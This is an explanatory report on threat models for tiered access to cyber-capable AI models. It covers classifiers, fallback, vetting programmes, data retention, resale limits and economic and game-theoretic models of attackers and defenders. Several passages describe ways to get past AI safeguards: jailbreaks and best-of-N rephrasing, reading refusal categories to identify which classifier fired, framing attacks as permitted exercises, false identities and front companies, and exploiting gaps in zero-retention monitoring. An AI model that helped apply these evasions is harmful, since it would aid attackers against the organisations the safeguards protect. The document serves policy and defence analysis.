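# Threat models across access tiers to one AI capability, including insiders and organisations without access

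## What access tiers are and why they change the threat

Companies that build large AI models usually offer the same model in several ways: as a chat app, as an API (a service that other people's software can call), as a restricted version for organisations the company has checked, and in whatever form their own staff use. Each of these is an access tier, with its own eligibility rules, safeguards and monitoring. Tiers matter to security because the same model may be far more useful to an attacker through one tier than through another. Companies have taken tiered access furthest in cybersecurity, followed by biology.

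The clearest example is Anthropic's release of one model under two names on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests before release, reports that the two have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in the safeguards around them.

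### One request, two outcomes

Suppose someone has found a crash in a web browser and asks Fable 5 for an exploit, which is code that uses the crash to take control of the program. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens this conversation as it screens all Fable 5 traffic. If the probe flags the conversation, it goes to a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it judges risky. The two results together determine whether Fable is allowed to answer, and it is not allowed to answer a request this explicit.

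What happens after a block depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the request runs again on Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The app notifies the user of the change, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Opus also has safeguards and may refuse too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

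An API customer whose request is refused on cybersecurity grounds does not automatically get an answer from another model, but can arrange for this in advance. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, with the category "cyber". The category helps an honest developer decide what to do next, but an attacker can also use it to identify which classifier fired. Anthropic bills for some refusals to make large-scale probing expensive, but only in categories where false alarms are rare. Cybersecurity is not yet one of them, so a cyber refusal that arrives before any output is free, though it still counts towards the account's rate limit.

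On Mythos 5, an approved cyberdefender gets the full model's answer. Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos differ a little. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, written for developers, says Mythos has no classifiers, while the launch announcement says the safeguards are lifted only "in some areas". The announcement is probably more exact, since it also describes a planned biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so a vetted biologist would still not get an exploit.

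The classifiers also block many harmless requests by design. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Early data put fallback at under 5% of Fable sessions, but that average includes people who use the model for spreadsheets and essays. Anthropic warns people doing security work to expect high rates. The classifiers therefore also hinder defenders who have not passed the vetting.

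Anthropic has kept this split in later releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported it for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described it again in November. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Fable is available to all users and Mythos only to organisations that apply and qualify. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, blocked cyber requests on Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8 in most of the company's applications, while biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

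### What the model can do and what a user can reach

A model's capability is what it can do without restrictions, but a given user may have access to much less. The system card gives a rough measure of the difference, because Anthropic ran the same tests on Mythos 5 and on Opus 4.8, the fallback model for requests blocked on Fable.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known bug from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
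| Crash open-source software without hints about the bug (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Steps completed towards full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Write a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The last row comes from 250 attempts per model, starting from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found. The set-up left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a success there is still some way from a break-in on a real computer. Across the table, the two models are close at reproducing known bugs but far apart at turning bugs into working exploits. An attacker who can write exploits and only needs help finding the flaw therefore loses fairly little by being limited to the weaker model, while an attacker who needs a model to do the whole job loses nearly all the benefit.

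Anthropic concluded from these results that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the other tools available to them, so it depends on what those tools are. Anthropic's launch announcement instead makes the comparison with help someone could get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Fable 5 could offer nothing beyond Opus 4.8 and still greatly help someone who previously had only a search engine.

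A jailbreak, a prompt or set-up that gets past the safeguards, can also take a public user beyond the fallback model and closer to the full model's capability. Anthropic does not think it can rule out jailbreaks. It expects the cyber classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. A Fable user's access therefore depends partly on how much time and money the user is willing to spend.

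Entry cost is everything an attacker must spend or risk to use a capability, including money, time, skill, the identity they have to show and their exposure to detection. For an exploit writer, Fable's entry cost is mostly skill and time. For Mythos, it might be a credible application from a security firm, a stolen login or a bribe. Meeting one of these entry costs does not help an attacker much with the other.

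A threat model describes who might attack, what they can reach, what an attack would require of them and what they want. A criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service may both want to get into the same electricity company, but only the intelligence service is likely to have the patience to place someone at an approved partner. Tightening the classifiers on the public product would hinder the gang but would not affect a spy working at the partner.

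### Five positions, and open weights

Five positions cover most of the relationships that people and organisations can have to a restricted capability. Open weights are the extreme case, because anyone can download the model parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. The entries for hosted access follow Anthropic's arrangements where it has published them.

| Position | Automation and volume | Safeguards | Identity checks | Logging | Can access end? |
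|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer user | Provider's apps, within usage limits | Full, with automatic fallback | Account, payment if due | By the provider, 30 days by default | Yes |
| API customer | Software sends requests in bulk, up to rate limits | Full, with optional fallback | Account and payment | As above, with exceptions for some businesses | Yes |
| Vetted partner | Like an API customer | Some removed | Provider checks the organisation | As above, with exceptions for some partners | Yes |
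| Insider | Depends on the job | Often fewest | Employer's checks | Employer's internal monitoring | Yes, except for anything already copied |
| Organisation without direct access | None | None to rely on | None | Cannot see the attacker's logs | Nothing to end |
| Open weights | Limited by hardware | Removable | None | None | No |

A consumer user reaches the model through a chat app or a similar product. Consumer users once typed one message at a time, but subscriptions now include agents such as Claude Code that work through long tasks alone, so this tier has gained some of the automation that was once limited to the API. Providers know little about who is behind a consumer account. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A provider can easily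 revoke hosted access, but may find it hard to limit the revocation to the intended people.

An API customer can write a program that tries a thousand phrasings of the same request. Anthropic's bug bounty on its classifiers paid outsiders for jailbreaks, but the contestants had no API access, which prevented highly automated attacks. Anthropic listed this among the reasons for caution about the results. API customers can also build products for people the provider never meets. The provider's logs then show all of a product's users as one busy account, so an attacker among them is hard to distinguish from the rest.

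With a vetted partner, the provider relies less on checking requests and more on checking the organisation that makes them. It drops some safeguards because it has reason to trust the organisation, so it depends on that trust and on whatever monitoring remains. The monitoring has gaps. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets 30 days of data retention as the default for safety monitoring, but eligible partners that already had an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data can keep it until a new system can run the checks on data in their own infrastructure. In June, Anthropic had required 30-day retention for all traffic on models of this class.

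Insiders are individuals whose jobs at the developer, a vendor or an approved partner give them access that outsiders lack. Their access can also be deeper. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where a person sends requests and reads the outputs, from grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which includes the ability to retrain it. Consumer and ordinary API accounts are black-box. Deeper access makes tampering and theft of the weights easier unless other safeguards compensate. Black-box access can also be dangerous if the model is a "helpful-only" version, which developers use for testing and which does not refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious outside evaluator who uses such a version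 for help with a cyberattack. They think technical and legal controls can probably contain the risks of wider access.

The threat from an insider also depends on where they work. In a discussion of harm that the model itself might cause, Anthropic wrote that it can monitor use inside the company much better than use at third parties. If that holds for human misuse, a partner's employee may have access nearly as good as an Anthropic engineer's, with less supervision. Insiders could also sabotage the model. The malicious insider in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) plants a weakness in the training data or the weights. Sabotage needs different defences from those that stop an employee lending out a login.

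An organisation without direct access cannot use the restricted capability, but someone who has it or an equivalent can attack that organisation. A hospital that pays for Fable is in this position for exploit-finding, because its subscription does not include what Mythos offers a Glasswing partner. If a partner finds a flaw in software the hospital runs, the hospital may still receive the fix as an ordinary update, provided it installs updates promptly. Some organisations may also buy output-only access, a service that returns finished results such as a patch without letting the customer direct the model.

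Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer who releases a model with open weights cannot withdraw it from anyone with enough computing power to run it, enforce filters on local copies, or stop users from cheaply removing the safety training. The permanence of open weights also benefits users who fear losing access. Hosted models can add to the supply of open models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for distillation partly because someone could release the copy without safeguards.

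### Where the idea came from

Developers rationed access to AI before these models existed. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages from February to November, from a small version to the full weights, so that it and others could watch for misuse during the release. Staged release delayed access, but in the end anyone could get a copy. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, described a more lasting form of control, in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through "controlled, arm's length interactions". The developer limits what users may do and guards against their modifying the system to escape those limits. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, also by Shevlane, contrasts this with open-sourcing, where anyone can download a copy. Fable and Mythos are structured access with two settings, and a private programme for defenders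 that opens before the public product adds some of GPT-2's staging.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about who can reach the capability is uneven. Providers' published rules set out who should have access but include little about how well those rules are enforced. Researchers use formal models to work out who gains from a restriction, but the models rest on assumptions about attackers and defenders that are hard to check. Controlled tests measure the barriers directly, but the provider often runs or pays for them, and the testers have less time than a determined attacker. Reports of misuse on live accounts cover only the people a provider caught and chose to write about. Researchers who study resold accounts and other unofficial routes struggle to establish which model a seller is supplying. Case reports on insiders and vendors are few and sometimes rest on allegations. Surveys of organisations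 without access depend on how well respondents know their own defences. The suspension of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 is the closest thing to a natural experiment, but it lasted less than three weeks and involved one company's models, and attackers and defenders could use others.

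## What providers require at each tier

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish what an applicant must show before they relax a model's cyber safeguards. An attacker who applies under false pretences has to meet the same requirements, so these give a first estimate of how hard it is to gain access this way.

### From chosen partners to an application form

Anthropic began by choosing most of the organisations itself. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these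 partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than it could select individually.

OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, starting with identity checks that individuals could take. In April it began extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria such as know-your-customer checks, which resemble a bank's checks on new customers. It still reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work, for customers in the highest tiers. It also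 released that model's successor only as a limited preview, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

The two companies' requirements have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals as well as organisations, while OpenAI requires a separate approval for its strongest cyber model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power, since AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

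### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since 6 October 2026: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos 5.2, but they differ in which cyber safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Someone using Mythos with Defense Access should therefore still run into blocks on exploit development, and you can no longer tell what a person can do with the model from its name alone. Anthropic's product page describes Mythos 5.2 as a model for vetted organisations, but the programme also admits individuals to Defense Access.

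The table compares the three tiers with ordinary Claude accounts as of December 2026.

| Access | Who can get it | What it offers for security work | What the applicant must show | Users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free account | Anyone who accepts the terms | No Fable 5.2, and no entry to the programme | An account | One | None |
| Paid plan or API | Anyone who pays | Fable 5.2 with full cyber safeguards | An account and payment | Depends on the plan | None |
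| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Identity, a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations on Enterprise or API | Penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | As above, plus proof of security testing work | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
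| Specialized Access | Organisations on Enterprise or API with authority to test critical systems | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques | As above, plus the authority to test and the tasks Red Team Access blocks | 25 | None set |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a passport, driving licence or other government photo ID. Anthropic requires the physical document and may ask for a live selfie, so a scan of someone else's passport should not be enough. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

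Red Team Access requires evidence of real testing work. An established security firm needs only one item in its own name: a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams) or a recent CVE credit (public acknowledgement for finding a catalogued software flaw). A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and must publish information about its testing services. It also needs two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must give its leader's name and its approximate size, show that the company has a security programme, provide some evidence of the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

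Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic steers most operators towards Defense Access. The exception is members of Project Glasswing, who move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models, according to the version of the rules Anthropic published in October.

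Most of the security controls protect approved accounts from theft and would do little to expose a false applicant. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use it. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and the replacement of API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing. A hardware key meets this requirement because it does not work on a fake login page. Anthropic will ban long-lived API keys in this tier on the same day. It recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and gets a short-lived credential.

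The higher tiers also have controls against insiders. Organisations must run background checks, use company accounts and devices, and restrict outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. In both tiers, only members of the team named in the application can join. The limits of 75 and 25 users leave fewer people for an attacker to bribe or impersonate. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds it, the whole organisation loses access until it is back within the limit.

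Defense Access is looser. On a Team plan it applies to every user, including people who never do security work. Anthropic limits the risk by keeping most offensive work out of the tier. It also prohibits some activity at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply to an approved penetration tester.

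### OpenAI's Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue, for defensive tasks such as malware analysis and incident response, and Red, for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test that gives an idea of how useful each tier was to an exploit writer in August. OpenAI sent models requests for exploit chains, ways around login systems and other advanced techniques, and counted how many requests the models completed.

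| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Passing the checks for Blue would have gained an attacker almost nothing on these requests. But the test measures whether a model responds, and Sol had the skill to do the work. With Blue access, it beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test, within the standard limit of 300 turns. The low completion rate therefore probably depends partly on how a request looks. An attacker with Blue access who made an attack resemble a permitted exercise might get more than 2% of their requests completed.

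OpenAI has since published rules that tie each tier to particular models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but customers need Red to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI is stricter here than Anthropic, whose lowest tier includes its newest Mythos model. OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organisations, though it has made exceptions for some individuals. It warns that a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

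An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key whose login credential the owner cannot copy to another device. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. The key makes it harder to steal an approved person's account, but it does not show whether that person is honest.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026, requires separate approval on top of Red. Customers must send requests from approved network addresses, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere. Customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from storing any of their data must also set up Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across many requests without OpenAI staff reading them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

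### Money and other costs

Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and the price does little to keep people out of the restricted tiers. Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both at $10 and $50. Axios reported in September that Fable 5.1's base price was unchanged. In November Anthropic priced Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2. A code review that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would have cost $3,750 on Mythos Preview and now costs $1,200 on Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2.

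OpenAI charges extra for its strongest cyber model. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a listing in a software directory, lists it at $20 and $100, well above the general GPT-6 models. The same code review would cost $3,000. That might deter a hobbyist, but a criminal group expecting a large ransom could easily pay it. OpenAI and Anthropic also subsidise defenders. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing and its other participants, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits. Applying costs little too, and in mid-2026 Anthropic described its verification programme as free.

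To use the higher tiers, an attacker mainly needs an identity that passes a check and, for Red Team Access, a record of security work that Anthropic can verify. The attacker must then wait for a decision, and every request after that comes from an account tied to that identity. This traceability may deter a criminal most, because a single detected attack could waste a company that took a year to build.

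### Keeping customer data

Traceability depends on the provider being able to review an account's past activity. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the company's 30-day retention rule by pointing to attacks that are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rephrases a single prompt many times, and each attempt might look harmless on its own. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many ordinary-looking steps.

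Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. When an automated system flags one, a few approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. These controls guard against Anthropic's own insiders, because a month of security work by the world's largest software companies would be worth stealing.

The rule affected businesses with no-storage agreements, known as zero data retention, but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Businesses with an exemption can keep zero data retention in the verification programme for internal work. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the real-time classifiers still check their traffic. But a slow attack spread over many requests would be harder to find, so an exempt customer with a dishonest employee or a stolen login is a weak point.

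Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support human review of flagged requests, which Anthropic normally requires in the programme. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption. It plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its forthcoming system for checking data in customers' own infrastructure. In August The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had been working on the system with more than 100 customers.

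OpenAI decides on data retention separately from Daybreak approval. In April it warned that customers using its more permissive models might face limits on zero data retention, especially on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

### Resale and finished results

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid approved customers to pass on their access. Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and Anthropic can remove an organisation that serves customers without separate permission. OpenAI bans resale, proxying (forwarding other people's requests) and embedding Daybreak in products for outsiders. Without these bans, one approved company could supply hundreds of people the provider had never checked.

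The alternative is output-only access, in which someone receives a result such as a patch but cannot prompt the model, and so cannot ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm.

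Anthropic offers this in several forms. Claude Security, its own scanner, examines a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch. The scanner now runs on Mythos 5.2, but it does not give customers access to Mythos elsewhere. In a managed service, a security firm's staff operate the model for a client, who receives only work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, the client uses software built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic began taking applications for constrained products after October, and only for defensive products with data retention switched on. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

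OpenAI has a partner programme for the same purpose. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike may build its models into security products and managed services.

Output-only access should stop an attacker who needs the model to write the exploit. It is weaker against someone who can write exploits but needs help finding flaws, because a vulnerability report identifies them. A patch can also help such an attacker, since a skilled person can often work out the flaw from the fix. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for code the customer owns, but most companies' code includes open-source components. An attacker scanning a popular open-source project might look much like a company checking the software it depends on.

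### Three applicants

A bug hunter who works alone is paid by companies for reporting flaws. Anthropic counts this as internal use if the hunter works independently and follows each company's rules. With a paid plan, photo ID, a description of the work and the required login security, the hunter could have Defense Access in two days. This would let the hunter confirm that a suspected flaw is real, but not develop a full exploit, which can help prove how serious the flaw is. Developing one requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. At OpenAI, the hunter would also need a hardware key and could apply only for Blue.

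The hunter might get further by registering a company. A security firm can support its application with a single recent CVE credit in its own name, and Anthropic's checklist sets no minimum age for a firm that has one. But Anthropic warns that meeting the checklist does not guarantee approval, and a one-person company would still have to attest to the controls for Red Team Access.

A testing firm with three employees and no CVE credit has a slower route. It needs a year-old registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work, all of which an honest firm may well have. Background checks and controls on devices and network traffic could take a firm this size more effort than the application. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but demand has made reviews longer. In the meantime, it grants the firm Defense Access if the firm qualifies.

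Approval would still not cover work for the firm's clients, because testing other companies' systems counts as external use. For that, the firm has to register a managed service, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI appears more flexible. Its rules allow work on systems that the owner has explicitly authorised the user to test, as long as the client gets no access to Daybreak. To do advanced offensive work, the firm would still need approval for Red.

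A criminal who wants help breaking into companies could apply for Defense Access under a false identity. The main obstacles are the document check and the possible selfie. A forged passport might fail, but an accomplice with a genuine passport and a plausible account of freelance security work might pass. If Anthropic refused, an applicant could try again after seven days. If approved, the criminal would get help with analysing malware and checking flaws, but would still lack permission for exploit development, and Anthropic would have a month of records linked to a real person.

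Red Team Access would give a criminal much more but would require a front company. A newly registered company with no record in security would fail the checklist for small firms because of its age. An older company would still need certified testers and evidence of client work, and Anthropic gives more weight to public registries and certification directories than to screenshots or LinkedIn profiles. Forging all this would be slow, and a reviewer might notice even one false item. The CVE credit may be a weak point because a criminal skilled enough to find a flaw could report it honestly and apply with the credit. The main obstacles would then be the business verification and the risk of later detection.

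A foreign intelligence service could meet many of these requirements with a real company and qualified staff. Anthropic's October rules would still allow it to refuse the company if someone might divert the capability, if a government could compel the company to hand over access, or if the work is ultimately for military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, the service would also have to show authority to test critical systems and pass a review involving the US government. Recruiting someone inside an approved organisation would probably be easier.

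### How much the rules prove

Some of the intended barriers depend on applicants telling the truth. Anthropic can enforce seat limits and API key expiry through its console, but it has much more difficulty verifying whether a firm ran background checks or restricted its network traffic, so it asks the organisation to attest that these controls are in place. A dishonest firm can do so without implementing them.

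The instructions are also inconsistent in places. Anthropic's application checklist asks organisations in the two higher tiers to replace API keys every seven days, but its console set-up steps require them to turn keys off entirely. The difference affects estimates of what a thief could do with a stolen key.

Identity checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Blue accounts, removed access from those affected and told them to apply again. It did not say whether the fault had let in anyone it should have refused. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partner organisations it had chosen, but outsiders still gained unauthorised use of it.

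## Formal models of who gains and loses from restricted access

An attacker who finds one access tier too hard to enter can try another, switch to a different AI model or give up. Economists and computer scientists have modelled these choices with equations. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in them, so their forecasts deserve little weight, but the equations show which facts an argument for or against restricting access depends on.

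### The attacker's choice of route

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice between expected gains and expected costs. The same rule can describe an attacker choosing a route to an AI model:

payoff = (chance of success × gain) − entry cost − expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the attacker's loss if detected. It is normally part of entry cost, but separating it makes the effect of monitoring easier to see. The attacker takes the route with the highest payoff, or stays out if every payoff is negative. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) uses a similar rule for people who try to fool biometric checks.

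*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) puts the value of an attack to the attacker at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Software with a thousandth of the users costs less to attack, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have favoured popular software. An AI model that lowers the cost of exploits would make less popular software worth attacking too.

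This example compares three routes with fictional costs and success rates. A public account works 50% of the time and costs $2,000, including the expected penalty. A stolen login at a vetted partner works 80% of the time and costs $100,000. An open-weight model on rented hardware works 20% of the time and costs $10,000. The table gives each attacker's payoff in thousands of dollars.

| Attacker | Gain from a successful attack | Public account | Stolen partner login | Open-weight model | Public account after tightening |
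|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 10 | 3 | −92 | −8 | −1.5 |
| Small gang | 100 | 48 | −20 | 10 | 3 |
| Large gang | 200 | 98 | 60 | 30 | 8 |
| Spy agency | 2,000 | 998 | 1,500 | 390 | 98 |

At first the amateur and both gangs use public accounts, while the spy agency steals a partner's login. Then the provider tightens its classifiers, and public accounts work only 5% of the time. The amateur gives up, the small gang moves to the open-weight model and the large gang moves to the stolen login. The change doesn't affect the spy agency, which was already using a stolen login.

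All three criminals are worse off, but their victims may not be better off. If victims lose what attackers gain, their expected losses rise from $155,000 to $180,000, because the large gang now uses a route that works more often. The result reverses if the provider also protects partner logins well enough that a stolen one costs more than $130,000. The large gang then prefers the open-weight model, and expected losses fall to $60,000.

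Attackers can also change how hard they try. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker chooses the amount of effort that gives the largest expected gain after costs. A stricter safeguard might therefore lead to a smaller attack by the same route.

Criminologists call the gangs' moves displacement, meaning that prevention in one place pushes crime somewhere else. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) predicts that demand for AI would similarly move to unofficial channels and foreign providers, where oversight is weaker, if people lost access and had no supervised alternative. Subsidised access in monitored cloud services would keep more of the activity visible, though not the activity of people determined to avoid oversight. Gomes's evidence is mostly about chip smuggling and employees who use AI tools their companies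 have banned, so it is little help in estimating how many attackers would move.

Closer evidence on criminals comes from "booters", websites that sell attacks which flood a target with traffic. After the FBI seized 15 of them in December 2018, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one returned under a new domain, registered six months before the seizure, and was among the world's million most popular sites within three days. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), which studied a later global takedown, found that some users moved between booters, while others did not notice the seizures and kept sending hundreds of requests. Displacement was therefore only partial. It may be slower for AI, because a booter customer only has to find another website, while a gang that wants a partner's login may need months.

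### A race between the patch and the exploit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a lab deciding when to release a new AI model that is useful to both attackers and defenders. The lab can release the model to everyone at once, give defenders a head start, or keep it from both sides. A defender and an attacker then race over a few software flaws. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader, here the lab, commits to a plan first while anticipating how the others will respond. The lab wants to limit the damage to the defender, but it loses money for every week it delays public release.

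In Landolt and colleagues' formal model, the defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use it every week against anyone who has not installed the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new software to work out what the flaw was. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has, except that shipping always succeeds. Installation takes nine weeks whatever AI anyone has, a figure they took from an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw.

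A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. The times below are the sums of these averages over the steps for a single flaw, using the paper's success rates. They leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

| AI models in use | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
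| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better AI speeds up both sides, but it speeds up the attacker more. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's extra steps, but the attacker's lead under equal access also depends on their estimated success rates. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rises from 4% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rises from 9% to 31%. With GPT-4o, the defender usually ships a patch first despite having more steps to complete.

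The last row of the table shows why early access helps. If the attacker has to stay on the older model, the defender is ahead again by about a week and a half. Users still need nine weeks to install the patch, so the lead does not prevent all the damage, but installation starts sooner.

In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the defender's welfare only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. One unit is roughly the damage from a week of exploiting an unpatched flaw. Attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but damage probably stays level because more of the attacks reach systems that already have the patch. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

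If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 permanently while the defender has Mythos Preview, welfare improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. A lab that plans to release the model eventually can give the defender only a temporary lead, and the best one in the game lasts 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it improves welfare by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, which provides most of the benefit of a permanent lead.

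The capability figures behind these results came from five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues gave them benchmark results and other evidence and asked each to estimate the weekly success rates. When the researchers varied the rates according to how much the five disagreed, a head start was still the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which pair of models they compared. But five personas on one model may share the same mistakes, which this test would not reveal.

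The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. The window is 24 weeks if the two sides race over two flaws and 12 if they race over one. It also shrinks as delay costs the lab more. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values and found that some window was worthwhile at every value they tried.

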